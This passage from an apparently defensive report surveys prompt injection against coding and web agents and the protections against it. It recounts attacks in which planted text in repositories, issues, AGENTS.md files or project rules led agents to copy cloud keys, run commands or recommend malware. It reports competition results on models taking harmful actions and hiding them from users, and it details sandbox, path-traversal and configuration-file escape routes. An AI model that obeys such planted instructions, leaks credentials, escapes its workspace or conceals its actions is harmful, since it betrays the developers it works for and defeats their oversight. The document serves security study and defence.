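Monperrus counts GPTBot as having carried out all three prompts. This is possible, but a crawler can also find an address in a page's text and open it without a model following any instruction. He concluded that another crawler, Bytespider, had done this. GPTBot left the name blank or sent the placeholder from the prompt unchanged, as we would expect from a program copying an address.

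The log doesn't show how many agents read a prompt, so we can't calculate a rate of obedience from 0 out of 48. An agent that read the page and ignored the prompt would have sent nothing to the script, and 32 of the 48 requests were background traffic that sent no information. None of the visitors was identified as a coding agent. The experiment shows that automated visitors act on addresses in hidden text, but it doesn't show that any of them understood the request.

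Asking for the agent's name was still a good idea. A visitor could not copy its own name from the page, so a correct name would have been much stronger evidence than a visit to the address. The experiment ended early because someone reported the hidden text to the hosting company as a policy violation, although the text could only add a line to a log.

### From WASP to a public competition

WASP, a benchmark that Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025, tests web agents under controlled conditions. It places injections in web pages and runs the agent through a complete task in a browser. Later work, including *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), refers to it.

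*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives WASP's attack success rates as 16% to 86%, without specifying whether the agents completed the attacker's goal or only started on it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that WASP covers only what happens in the browser, so it can't show what happens when a coding agent applies a page's advice in a terminal. WASP is best read as an early measurement of browser agents rather than coding agents.

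A fixed set of attacks also becomes less informative as developers train against it. The security company Gray Swan therefore invited the public to invent new ones, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the three-week competition, in which 464 people attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes.

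The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents with tools such as e-mail, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen. In each, an agent was partway through a harmless task and about to read something the participant had written, such as a web page or a pull request description. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then gave the user a final message that showed no sign of it. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants could not pick a favourite target.

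Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. These rates exclude four scenarios from an opening round. Participants found a successful attack on Gemini in all 37 remaining scenarios, but on Opus in only 13.

Attacks succeeded less often in the coding scenarios (2.5%) than in those with other tools (4.8%) or a screen (3.1%). The researchers suggest that the coding conversations, taken from real sessions, may have been more like the models' safety training. Haiku's low rate is mildly reassuring for Claude Code's page reader, though the contest did not test that design.

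These figures are all lower than the rates of harmful action because they count only attacks that the agent also concealed. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of cases and concealed it in its final message in about half of those. Opus concealed the action in about a quarter of the cases where it took it, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A final message that discloses a leaked key is useful to the developer, but it arrives after the key has leaked.

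The totals do not measure everyday risk, because every attempt in the contest contained an attack, whereas very few web pages do. The participants also had more information than a real attacker normally would, since they could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. That seems right for the people and methods in the contest, but a more skilled or better-funded attacker could succeed more often.

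The success rates also depend on which attacks are counted. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked and submit only the promising results for judging. Successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. When the researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model, Opus followed 2.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 45%, compared with 8.5% in the contest.

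A low success rate per attempt is still a problem if attempts take little effort. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who makes 139 independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. In the contest, successes against each model kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

The ranking of models is probably more reliable than the rates, because the number of people attacking a model had no clear relation to its score. But the models are old, and most had step-by-step reasoning turned off. Newer models may do better. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, followed only 16% of the 2,679 attacks.

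### Fake skills that agents found by searching

In July 2026, the browser company Island described in *AgentBaiting* a criminal campaign that reached agents through ordinary web searches. Island reported about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, which it calls FakeGit. More than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers, often for familiar products such as Gmail or Docker. Their README files contained instructions to download and run a program that installed software to steal passwords and login sessions.

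Researchers at two other companies had already reported fake MCP servers that delivered the same malware, according to The Hacker News (2026). Island's new claim was that agents find these pages by themselves and pass on the instructions. Island asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing video prompts and explain how to install it. Claude searched the web, opened two repositories and recommended the legitimate one. But it also offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation steps, including one to click past a security warning.

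When asked for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini listed a malicious repository first, and ChatGPT called the same one the best place to start. In other runs, Claude inspected the repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

These examples show that the problem is real, but Island did not measure how often it happens. It doesn't report how many searches it tried or how many runs ended in a refusal. Island also sells a browser that monitors what people and agents download.

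The agents in these tests gave advice that a person would still have had to follow. The Hacker News describes agents as carrying out the attacker's wishes without any human involvement, which goes beyond this evidence. Island warns that an agent with permission to install software could follow such advice itself, but its published examples don't include such a case.

The number of victims is also hard to estimate from the campaign's size. Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories, but a download does not show that anyone was harmed, and most people would have found these projects without an agent's help. More than 600 listings for the fake skills and servers appeared in public registries, and some registries copied the README along with its download link. A listing in such a registry is therefore not evidence that anyone has reviewed the project.

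Unlike most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, the instructions on FakeGit's pages were in plain view, were addressed to anyone who wanted the product, and answered the user's question. Discarding hidden text would not have removed them, and a separate reader could reasonably have included them in its answer. Restricting the agent to well-known sites would not have helped either, because the pages were on GitHub.

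Island recommends that companies keep a catalogue of reviewed skills and servers, so that agents and employees don't have to search the open web for them. It also advises trying anything new on a machine without credentials or login sessions, and rejecting any skill or MCP server that installs through a downloaded executable. The last rule would have excluded these packages without anyone having to judge whether the page was trustworthy.

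## Requests for credentials

A credential is a secret that grants access, such as a password, an API key, a login token or an SSH key. Most credentials work for anyone who has them, from any computer, so a stolen one stays useful after the agent's session ends, usually until it expires or someone revokes it.

### Where credentials lie

| Place | What it often holds | Why an agent can reach it |
|---|---|---|
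| Environment variables | API keys for cloud services and model providers | Commands usually inherit them from the harness |
| Configuration files in the home folder | Cloud keys, tokens for publishing packages | The user's account can read them |
| Key folders | SSH keys for other machines | The user's account can read them |
| The project folder | Database passwords and test keys in .env files | It is the agent's workspace |
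| The agent's own files | Login tokens, keys for MCP servers, logs of old sessions | The harness needs them to work |
| Build servers | Tokens for publishing releases or changing a repository | The server passes them to the jobs it runs |

Environment variables are named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks guide developers to keep API keys there unencrypted. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports an audit that found keys in shell startup files, in .env files in workspaces and in configuration files that any account on the machine could read.

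Credentials in the agent's own files are easy to overlook. In *Blacklight*, Kramer (2026) catalogued what Codex, Claude Code and two other agents leave on a computer. Their login files can contain an access token, which may let someone else act as the user, and a refresh token, which can extend that access after the first token expires. Session logs can contain passwords that a user typed into a prompt or that a command printed.

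Connecting an agent to outside tools often requires more credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which provide such connections. In that analysis, 88% of the servers required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access without giving it the user's password.

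A sandbox doesn't necessarily hide credentials. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands is off by default. When a user turns it on, commands can still read nearly the whole computer, and it has no built-in list of credential files to block.

### Access and a way out

An attacker can obtain a secret through an agent only if the agent can access the secret and something the agent produces can reach the attacker. Removing either condition is enough to prevent the leak. For example, an agent with unrestricted internet access can't leak a key that it can't access. Both conditions are easier to control than whether a model will obey a planted request.

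A network request is the most direct way to leak a key, because the agent can run a command that sends it to the attacker's server. A commit is slower, since it stays on the machine until someone pushes it, but a push to a public repository exposes the key to everyone. An agent that handles issues can put a key in a public comment. The agent's final answer can also leak a key if anyone besides the user can read it. At a private terminal, only the developer sees the answer, but an automated job may post it under the issue that started the job.

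Secrets also leak through commits without an attack. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked secrets, counted nearly 29 million exposed on public GitHub in 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026). AI-assisted commits leaked secrets at about twice the rate of commits by human developers. The assistants may not have caused the difference, because people who use them may also work on different kinds of projects.

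If a developer removes one of these conditions, it has to stay removed. If an agent without network access copies a key into a temporary folder, a later session with network access could send the copy. Anthropic warns that an agent with too much freedom to write files could also change the system to regain network access. A key that enters the context goes to the model provider with each later query and may remain in the session log. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) therefore recommends keeping reusable credentials out of the context, which prevents most of these copies.

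### Codex and the copied keys

In July 2026 the security company Backslash reported an attack that met the first condition but, under default settings, not the second. In *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, Waizman (2026) tested Codex in exec mode, which runs a task from start to finish without asking the user anything. The project's AGENTS.md file contained an instruction to copy the user's Amazon cloud keys. When the user asked only for a greeting, Codex first copied the keys to a temporary folder, as a setup step that the project required, and then gave the greeting.

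The sandbox allowed the copy because it restricted where commands could write but not what they could read, and the temporary folder was writable. In other tests, Codex read and copied a file of npm tokens and the user's Git settings, which show where Git stores its passwords. Network access is off by default in this mode, so the keys would have stayed on the machine unless the user had turned it on or the attacker had another way to collect the copy.

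Waizman says that current versions of Codex block the specific instruction, and that the model now refuses and stops when a setup command targets a known credential file. He leaves open whether this change also covers commands that don't openly name such a file, leaks through MCP tools or environment variables, and requests split into several steps. He doesn't report successful attacks of these kinds on the patched version, and he gives no success rate for the original attack.

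He complains more broadly that Codex's protection depends on the mode. He says interactive mode asks for approval before every shell command, while exec mode never does. This seems overstated, because OpenAI says that in its standard interactive preset, Codex runs commands in the workspace automatically, and that the workspace includes temporary folders. Copying a readable file to one of those folders might therefore not trigger a prompt in interactive mode either. If so, switching to that mode is less effective than another of his recommendations, which is to stop the agent's processes from reading credential files at all. Blocking these files takes some care because Git, for example, normally reads the developer's name and e-mail address from one of them.

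### Cline: from a public issue to a release token

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose editor extension has more than five million installations. On December 21, 2025, its developers added a job to their GitHub repository that had Claude read and answer each new issue. Eight weeks later, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which was possible only because several security boundaries had failed.

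| Boundary | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Strangers can't instruct the agent | Any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, and the job put the issue's title straight into the prompt |
| An agent that sorts issues can only sort issues | It could also run shell commands |
| The issue job can't affect releases | It shared a cache of stored files with the nightly release job, which held the publishing tokens |
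| Tokens for nightly test versions can't publish normal releases | They could, because the publishing services tied them to the publisher or the package |
| A warning leads to a repair | Cline didn't act on reports for more than five weeks |
| Revoking the tokens ends the danger | Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active |

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it to Cline on January 1, 2026. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how Claude carried out the planted request in every test on his own copy of the repository. Khan wrote to Cline several more times and published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes of publication. The next day, an anonymous person wrote to Khan and claimed to hold Cline credentials that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked every token.

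On February 17, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's npm package, which also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that the version was available for about eight hours, that the program itself was unchanged and that OpenClaw is not malicious. Cline found no unauthorised releases of its editor extension. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that a hostile version of that extension could have run on millions of developers' machines.

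The first step of the real theft is less certain than the rest. Snyk says the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had found, but Khan calls the issue job only the most obvious way in. He found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between January 31 and February 3, before he published anything, but they don't show which issue started it.

The planted text let the attacker run commands through the agent, and the attack then spread through the shared cache to another job that had the publishing tokens, so the agent never needed to see them. Anyone with a stolen token could publish directly, without the approval that Cline required for its normal releases. Someone who checked only the permissions of the agent's own job might have thought it fairly safe, because that job could read the repository but not change its code, and its main secret was an Anthropic API key.

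Cline compares its setup to giving every GitHub user a shell on its build server. It has removed the AI jobs, and its release jobs no longer use the cache. Either change would have stopped the attack chain that Khan demonstrated. Cline says that any future AI automation will be read-only, with no shell.

### The Nx attack: malware that prompted the agent

The August 2025 attack on Nx, a popular tool for building software, did not use indirect prompt injection. People often group it with the Cline incident, and both involved npm tokens and AI agents.

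The attackers got Nx's npm token through an ordinary programming error in a build job, which ran commands that an outsider had put in the title of a pull request. No model was involved in that step. On August 26, the attackers published malicious versions of Nx packages, which stayed online for about four hours. When a developer installed one, a script searched the computer for secrets, tried to use any local AI tools to help, and uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) gives the company's own account of the attack.

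The malware was therefore already running with the developer's permissions when it started the agents. It gave them a prompt directly instead of leaving text for them to find. Training a model to distrust tool outputs would not help here, because the prompt arrived as a user's request. Snyk adds that the script started the agents with their approval prompts switched off.

Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) explains that the attackers mainly wanted a list of files likely to contain secrets, and that they tried at least four versions of the prompt. According to GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025), the malware targeted AI tools on 366 systems, and on 95 of them (26%) the tool wrote the requested list. Some agents explicitly refused to help search for credentials, but others may have failed because nobody had logged in to them.

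The refusals gave limited protection, because the script could search for secrets without an agent. GitGuardian found 2,349 different secrets in the uploaded data, about half of which still worked when it checked. Two days after the first attack, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. These repositories contained another 82,901 secrets, of which 11,168 were valid.

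### Keeping secrets out of reach and making them expire

The simplest protection is to run the agent where there are no valuable secrets. According to OpenAI, Codex's cloud service makes a user's secrets available while it installs the project's software and removes them before the agent starts. Developers running Codex on their own machines can block particular files. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* stops Codex from reading any workspace file whose name ends in .env.

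Lists of blocked files miss whatever their author forgot, such as a password in a file with a different name. They may also cover only some of the agent's tools. When a user blocks a file in Claude Code's sandbox settings, shell commands can't read it, but Claude's own file-reading tool still can unless a separate permission rule forbids it. Anthropic warns that even a read-only copy of the code may contain credentials, so giving the agent one doesn't solve the problem.

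The agent's own login is the hardest secret to remove, because the harness needs it to reach the model. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without its usual sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. GitHub keeps the model login in a separate container and routes the agent's model traffic through that container. But GitHub acknowledges in *Under the hood* (2026) that there is a trade-off between security and usefulness, because coding agents need broad access to compilers, scripts and the repository.

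If an agent must hold a token, the token should permit little and expire soon. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes an environment key with narrow permissions. Code that the agent writes can read this key, but the key can only be used to connect a computer as a workspace for the agent. An attacker who stole it would gain much less than from a general API key.

Cline and Nx have stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Their build servers now authenticate to npm for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal. This would have stopped the Cline attacker from using an old token on February 17. It wouldn't stop someone who controls the release job while it runs, because that job is allowed to publish, so Nx also requires a person to approve each release with a second authentication step.

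Narrow permissions help only if the service enforces them. Cline had separate tokens for its nightly versions, but in practice they were no weaker than the tokens for its regular releases. A team can check a token's limits by trying a forbidden operation with it, rather than relying on the token's name.

### Letting a broker use the secret

A broker is a program outside the agent's environment that holds a credential for the agent. The agent sends a request without the real credential. The broker checks the request, adds the credential, forwards the request to the service and returns the reply. In the design from *Caging the Agents*, the broker is a second container beside each agent, and it also limits the number, size and destinations of the agent's requests.

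Claude Code can do something similar for shell commands. It gives a command a placeholder instead of the real key, and a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real key when the command contacts an approved site. If a misled agent prints the key or writes it to a file, only the placeholder appears. However, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the swap. Also, if the user masks only part of a file and the search pattern matches nothing, commands on Linux can by default read the real file.

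A broker can also check what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a Git broker for Claude Code on the web. It attaches the real GitHub token only after checking, for instance, that the agent is pushing only to the branch set up for the task. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes extending this idea to SSH, so that an agent can have a particular action performed on a server without holding the key. The paper describes a prototype and a planned evaluation but reports no attack results, so we don't yet know how well the approach works.

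*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* points out that an agent that holds no secret can still request a destructive operation that its user is authorised to perform. For example, if a broker lets the agent delete cloud servers, a planted instruction can get it to delete one. The attacker loses that power when the session ends, which is an improvement over a stolen key, but someone still has to decide which operations the broker should allow.

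### Limiting and checking what leaves

An outbound allowlist permits connections only to named sites. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's own setup, which lets Codex reach the sites it is expected to need, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This stops a simple request to an attacker's server even if the agent has already read a key.

An attacker may still be able to receive data through a permitted site. The Nx malware, for example, sent its stolen data out through public GitHub repositories, and Anthropic warns that allowing all of github.com can make this kind of theft possible. Claude Code's proxy also relies by default on the site name that a program supplies, without inspecting the encrypted traffic, so hostile code may be able to reach a site that isn't permitted.

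Some tools aren't covered by the outbound allowlist. Claude Code's allowlist for sandboxed commands doesn't limit its WebFetch tool, and MCP servers run outside the sandbox. In OpenAI's hosted setup, some MCP connections start from OpenAI's own servers, so a firewall around the agent's machine can't block them. Outbound rules also can't keep a secret out of a final answer that the harness publishes.

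A scan of outgoing text can cover comments, commits and final answers. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes a system for running agents on GitHub's build servers in which the agent has read-only permissions and can only propose a comment or pull request, while a separate step has permission to post it. GitHub also removes secrets it recognises and has a model check the output for threats.

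Scanners work best on keys with a recognisable format and on secrets already on their list. They can miss ordinary passwords and encoded keys. The Nx malware encoded its stolen data twice, which GitGuardian interprets as an attempt to get past basic detection. Scanning is therefore most useful against accidental leaks and simple attacks.

Deleting the comment or commit that exposed a secret doesn't make the secret safe, since someone may already have copied it. The owner has to revoke it and confirm that it no longer works. When Cline tried to revoke its exposed npm token, the management page showed no active tokens, even though that token still worked. Cline now requires its staff to test the credential itself.

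## Requests to leave the workspace

A workspace is the folder and other resources that a user gives an agent for a task. A workspace escape occurs when the agent reads, writes, runs a command or opens a connection outside the workspace. Backslash's attack on Codex involved an escape because the cloud keys were outside the project. An escape can also do harm without accessing a secret, for example by changing a file that the user's shell runs at startup.

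The boundary has four parts.

| Part | Inside the boundary | Example of an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The project folder, and usually a temporary folder | Editing a startup file in the home folder |
| Processes | The commands the agent runs, and the programs they start | Getting a service outside the sandbox to start a program |
| Network | The sites the user has allowed | Connecting to any other site |
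| The agent's own settings | Nothing: the agent works under them but shouldn't change them | Adding a rule that widens its permissions |

The second row is easy to overlook. A sandbox can limit every program a command starts, but the command may still send a request to a program that was already running. Anthropic cites the example of Docker, which runs containers. A command that can reach Docker's control socket effectively has access to the whole machine.

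Reading an SSH key in the home folder is an escape by this definition, but the default sandbox settings of Codex, Claude Code and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) allow it.

An agent can also cross the boundary by mistake, without any planted instruction, so the boundary has to hold whatever the cause.

### Checking a path

When the model calls a file tool to open a file, it supplies the path as text. Suppose the workspace is /home/ana/shop and the model supplies /home/ana/shop/docs/../../notes.txt. Each ".." means "go up one folder", so the path leads to /home/ana/notes.txt, outside the workspace. A harness that checked only whether the path begins with /home/ana/shop would allow it.

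A symbolic link causes the same problem without any `..` in the path. It is an entry in one folder that points to a file or folder elsewhere, so a path that appears to stay inside the project can lead outside it.

The harness therefore has to find the real location before it compares anything:

1. It turns the request into a full path, starting from the root of the file system.
2. It works through that path one folder at a time, going up at each parent-folder step and following each link.
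3. It checks whether the result is the allowed folder or lies below it.

The last step has to compare whole folder names, because /home/ana/shop-old begins with the same characters as /home/ana/shop but is a different folder. In CapScope, Bouras and colleagues write the test as within(canon(p), π), where p is the path the model asked for, canon finds its real location and π is the allowed folder.

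According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks both the path the model requested and the file's real location. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. If the project contains a link to a private key stored elsewhere, a rule allowing access to the project doesn't cover the key, and a rule denying access to the key's folder blocks it even though that folder isn't in the requested path.

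After a path passes the check, another program could replace one of its folders with a link before the tool opens the file. Claude Code's file tools confirm when opening the file that the path still leads to the approved place. They refuse the request if they can't work out where a path leads, for example because its links form a loop.

### Why this check doesn't bind a shell command

A call to a file tool names the file, but a shell command is a small program, and the harness often can't tell from its text which files it will open. For example, a command that runs the tests may open hundreds of files without naming any of them.

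Claude Code also applies its file rules to commands it recognises, such as the one that prints a file. But Anthropic says the rules don't cover a search through a whole folder that contains a blocked file, or a Python script that opens files itself. Rules about commands match text, so a rule against pushing to a Git repository can miss a push written in another form. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

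CapScope has the same limit. Its path check applies to the file-reading tool, but its shell tool allows commands that can search outside the allowed folder. The shell tool may also allow a test runner, which executes whatever code the repository contains. Bouras and colleagues say that the process still needs a sandbox around it.

An operating-system sandbox checks each attempt by a running process to open a file or make a connection, rather than interpreting the command's text. If a test script tries to write to the home folder, the sandbox blocks the write, even if the harness approved the command that started the script. Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and bubblewrap on Linux.

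The sandbox does not cover Claude Code's file tools, local MCP servers or hooks. A user can apply the same limits to everything by running the whole harness in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic now offers a single setting that restricts only reads. It makes the file tools refuse paths outside the working folders and stops sandboxed commands from reading most of the user's other files.

### Sandbox and approval settings in three products

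OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what a command can reach, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask before acting. Turning off approval requests doesn't have to turn off the sandbox, but in some products the two settings affect each other.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | On by default | Off by default | On for commands that can work inside it |
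| What sandboxed commands can write | The project and temporary folders | The project, one temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project and temporary folders |
| Network for sandboxed commands | Off | No sites allowed at first | Blocked |
| When a command needs more | The user decides, or a reviewer model if the user chooses one | The user or a classifier decides, depending on the mode | The user or a classifier decides |
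| With nobody there to answer | The sandbox can stay on with all questions off | A one-off run refuses calls that need approval | In Auto-review mode, a classifier decides what can't run in the sandbox |

The Codex column describes a project under version control. Codex recommends starting in read-only mode in a folder without version control, and that recommendation would usually apply to a Downloads folder like the one in Forever Security's case.

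The first row for Claude Code matters most. With the sandbox off, the operating system restricts an approved command only by the permissions of the user's account. In interactive sessions, the classifier that reviews web fetches now usually approves commands too. Anthropic says that when Claude Code itself sends the request for review, it leaves out tool results, so hostile text on a web page can't influence the classifier directly. The request does include CLAUDE.md, so a line planted in that file would reach both the classifier and the model it reviews.

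Codex's optional reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action doesn't run. OpenAI uses this reviewer for its own staff but also requires Codex to stay in the sandbox.

According to a copy of Cursor's documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026), Auto-review mode runs calls on the user's allowlist immediately, runs other shell commands in the sandbox if it can, and sends all remaining calls to a classifier. The classifier can allow the call, tell the agent to try something else or ask the user. By default, the agent can read files outside the workspace without approval.

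Cursor says that commands on the allowlist skip the sandbox as well as the approval prompt. Claude Code has a similar risk, because the model can ask to rerun a failed sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and a rule the user added to stop repeated questions about that command also approves the rerun. A user who clicks "don't ask again" for a harmless-looking command may not realise that this can also let it run outside the sandbox. Anthropic provides a strict mode that turns off these retries.

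### What changes in unattended mode

Unattended runs show the difference between a sandbox and an approval policy most clearly, because nobody is there to say no.

In Codex, the user can turn off all approval prompts and keep the sandbox. A command that needs network access then fails, and the agent has to continue without it. A separate option turns off both the prompts and the sandbox, and OpenAI advises against using it.

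With the -p option, Claude Code performs one task and exits. According to Anthropic, these runs now start in Manual mode by default and refuse any call that would need a person's approval. The dontAsk mode also refuses such calls. These settings are safe but can leave a job unfinished, so the user has to list in advance what the agent may do.

Another mode, bypassPermissions, allows nearly all tool calls without asking the user. Even with the sandbox on, commands in this mode can connect to sites outside the allowed list, and the model can rerun a failed command outside the sandbox without asking, unless the user has set the strict options that prevent both. Anthropic says that this mode offers "no protection against prompt injection" and should run only in an isolated environment such as a container.

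A sandbox can also fail to start, for instance if the machine lacks a program it needs. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without a sandbox, though a setting makes it exit instead. OpenAI says that under Codex's newer permission profiles, which were in beta in May 2026, Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen limits. Refusing is the better default for an unattended run, since nobody would notice that the protection was missing.

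### Settings files inside the workspace

A project folder usually contains files that control the tools people use on it. A simple path check lets an agent edit these files because they are inside the workspace, but the edits can take effect outside it. For example, Claude Code's project settings can contain hooks, which the harness runs with the user's full access. An agent confined to the project could add a hook there, and the harness would later run it outside the sandbox.

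The three products therefore block writes by sandboxed commands to certain files within the workspace.

| Product | Protected from sandboxed commands |
|---|---|
| Codex | The .git folder and, where they exist, the .codex and .agents folders |
| Claude Code | Its own settings, skills, hooks and MCP configuration, shell startup files, editor settings, and Git's hooks and configuration |
| Cursor | Its own configuration, VS Code's settings folder, and Git's hooks and configuration |

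In Claude Code, no rule can exempt any of these files from protection. Removing the protection requires turning off the sandbox's file limits entirely, which a project's own settings can't do.

Neither Anthropic's list nor OpenAI's includes CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in the project folder. This makes sense if the aim is to protect files that the harness applies automatically, because instruction files only influence the model. But it means the sandbox wouldn't stop the AutoRedClaw attacks in which an agent copied a stranger's rule into its own instruction file.

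No list of read-only files can cover every file that will run later. OpenAI warns that build steps, scripts and package-manager hooks written inside the sandbox may later run outside it, when the developer or another tool uses them. An agent has to edit such files to do its job, so a harness can't simply make them read-only. The developer has to review the changes, or run the project's code in a sandbox too.

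A repository can also include settings for the agent. Anthropic says that in an interactive session, Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the user agrees to trust the folder. It applies the project's deny rules regardless, because they can only reduce what the agent may do. But one-off runs with `-p` never show the trust question. Anthropic tells users to decide before such a run what an unfamiliar repository may start on their machine, and provides options to ignore the repository's hooks and MCP servers.

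Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a similar question that Gemini CLI shows before loading any configuration from a project. The feature is off by default, so it protects only users who already know to turn it on.

Project settings can still loosen Claude Code's sandbox in some ways, such as by listing commands to run outside it, unless an administrator or the user has locked the sandbox. Until version 2.1.285, a project could also turn retries outside the sandbox back on after a user had turned them off in their own settings. Cursor is stricter in that local files can't weaken its built-in security rules or those set by a team's administrator.

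### CVE-2025-54135: from an instruction to a configuration file

An early Cursor vulnerability, CVE-2025-54135 (also known as CurXecute), shows why these protections exist. According to Bouras and colleagues, an indirect prompt injection led to the creation of an MCP configuration file for Cursor, which in turn led to an attacker's code running on the developer's machine.

The attack had two stages. The model first had to follow the planted instruction and change the MCP configuration file, which can name programs for the editor to start. The editor then acted on the new configuration without further help from the model. Training the model to resist planted instructions could have stopped the first stage but not the second. Write-protecting the configuration file would have stopped the attack before the second stage, even if the model had been fully misled.

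Cursor now protects its .cursor configuration folder regardless of what the user puts on the allowlist, so the flaw is best treated as an example of how this kind of attack works, not as a description of the current product.

### Miasma: one payload, five developer tools

In June 2026, attackers used configuration files on a much larger scale. The Miasma worm steals credentials for cloud services, npm and GitHub, then uses them to plant copies of itself elsewhere. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports that on June 3 the worm added a malicious program to source repositories, along with files that would start the program through five developer tools.

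| Tool | What started the program | Did a model have to obey an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A hook in the project's settings, at the start of a session | No |
| Gemini CLI | The same kind of hook | No |
| VS Code | A task set to run when someone opened the folder | No |
| npm | The project's test command | No |
| Cursor | A project rule telling the agent to run the program | Yes |

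Only the Cursor route was an indirect prompt injection, because the model had to read the rule, accept it and propose a command. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the harness ran the hook without consulting the model, so the model had no chance to refuse. In the npm route, a developer might run the tests, or an agent might run them as part of a normal repair, but neither has to believe anything an attacker wrote.

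Which defences help depends on how the program is started. A sandbox for shell commands could limit it in Cursor, where the agent would run it as a command, or wherever an agent ran the tests. The program needed the network to send out what it stole, so blocking connections would have prevented the most direct theft, unless someone had put the command on an allowlist. But Claude Code's shell sandbox wouldn't contain a hook, because hooks run outside it. There, the user has to rely on the prompt that asks whether to trust the folder, or on a container around the whole harness.

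SafeDep says starting Claude Code in an affected folder ran the program "with no further interaction". This may overstate the danger for interactive sessions. Anthropic's current documentation says Claude Code asks users whether they trust an unfamiliar folder, and when a user moves a session into one, the prompt lists the hooks the folder would activate. But someone who expects a familiar open-source project may well accept without reading the list, and someone who trusted the repository before the attack might not see the prompt.

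The worm pushed the same change to five repositories belonging to one maintainer within 49 seconds, which suggests a script using a stolen token. SafeDep couldn't confirm how the attackers first got in. A search of GitHub found 123 repositories with the Claude Code and Gemini CLI hooks, across dozens of accounts. One was Microsoft's durabletask, where the attackers had used a real contributor's stolen token and dated the change to 2020.

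SafeDep regards the count of 123 repositories as a minimum because GitHub's search doesn't cover every branch. We don't know how many developers opened one of these repositories, or how often Cursor's agent followed the planted rule. Miasma is strong evidence that criminals now target the configuration of coding agents, but it provides little evidence about how readily current models follow such a rule.

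The same worm also published 57 malicious npm packages that day. The packages published by the maintainer with the five repositories were clean, but copies of the source code were dangerous, and uninstalling a package didn't remove them. SafeDep advised anyone who had copied an affected repository after June 2 not to open the copy in an editor or agent or run its tests. It advised them to delete the copy and download a version of the project from before the attack.

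SafeDep also recommends that reviewers treat unexpected changes in the settings folders of agents and editors as possible attacks. Reviewers often skip these folders because they look like personal preferences. In this case, the change was described as a dependency update, although it added no dependencies.

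## Limiting what a misled agent can do

The sandboxes and path checks described above usually let an agent change any ordinary file in the project, so they would not stop it from following a planted instruction to edit the source code. Preventing such edits takes permissions limited to what the task, or even the current step, requires.

### A probability and a conditional guarantee

Developers can try to make the model less likely to obey a planted instruction, using training, warning prompts and filters on incoming text, or they can block the effect when it does obey. The best models have become very resistant to these instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models, with permission prompts off and no other safeguards, succeeded in an average of 0.09%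 of attempts, compared with 19.03% for the same attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode.

However, these rates come from 72 attack scenarios that the testers had optimised against an older Claude model. A new attack could succeed more often, and an attacker can usually try more than once.

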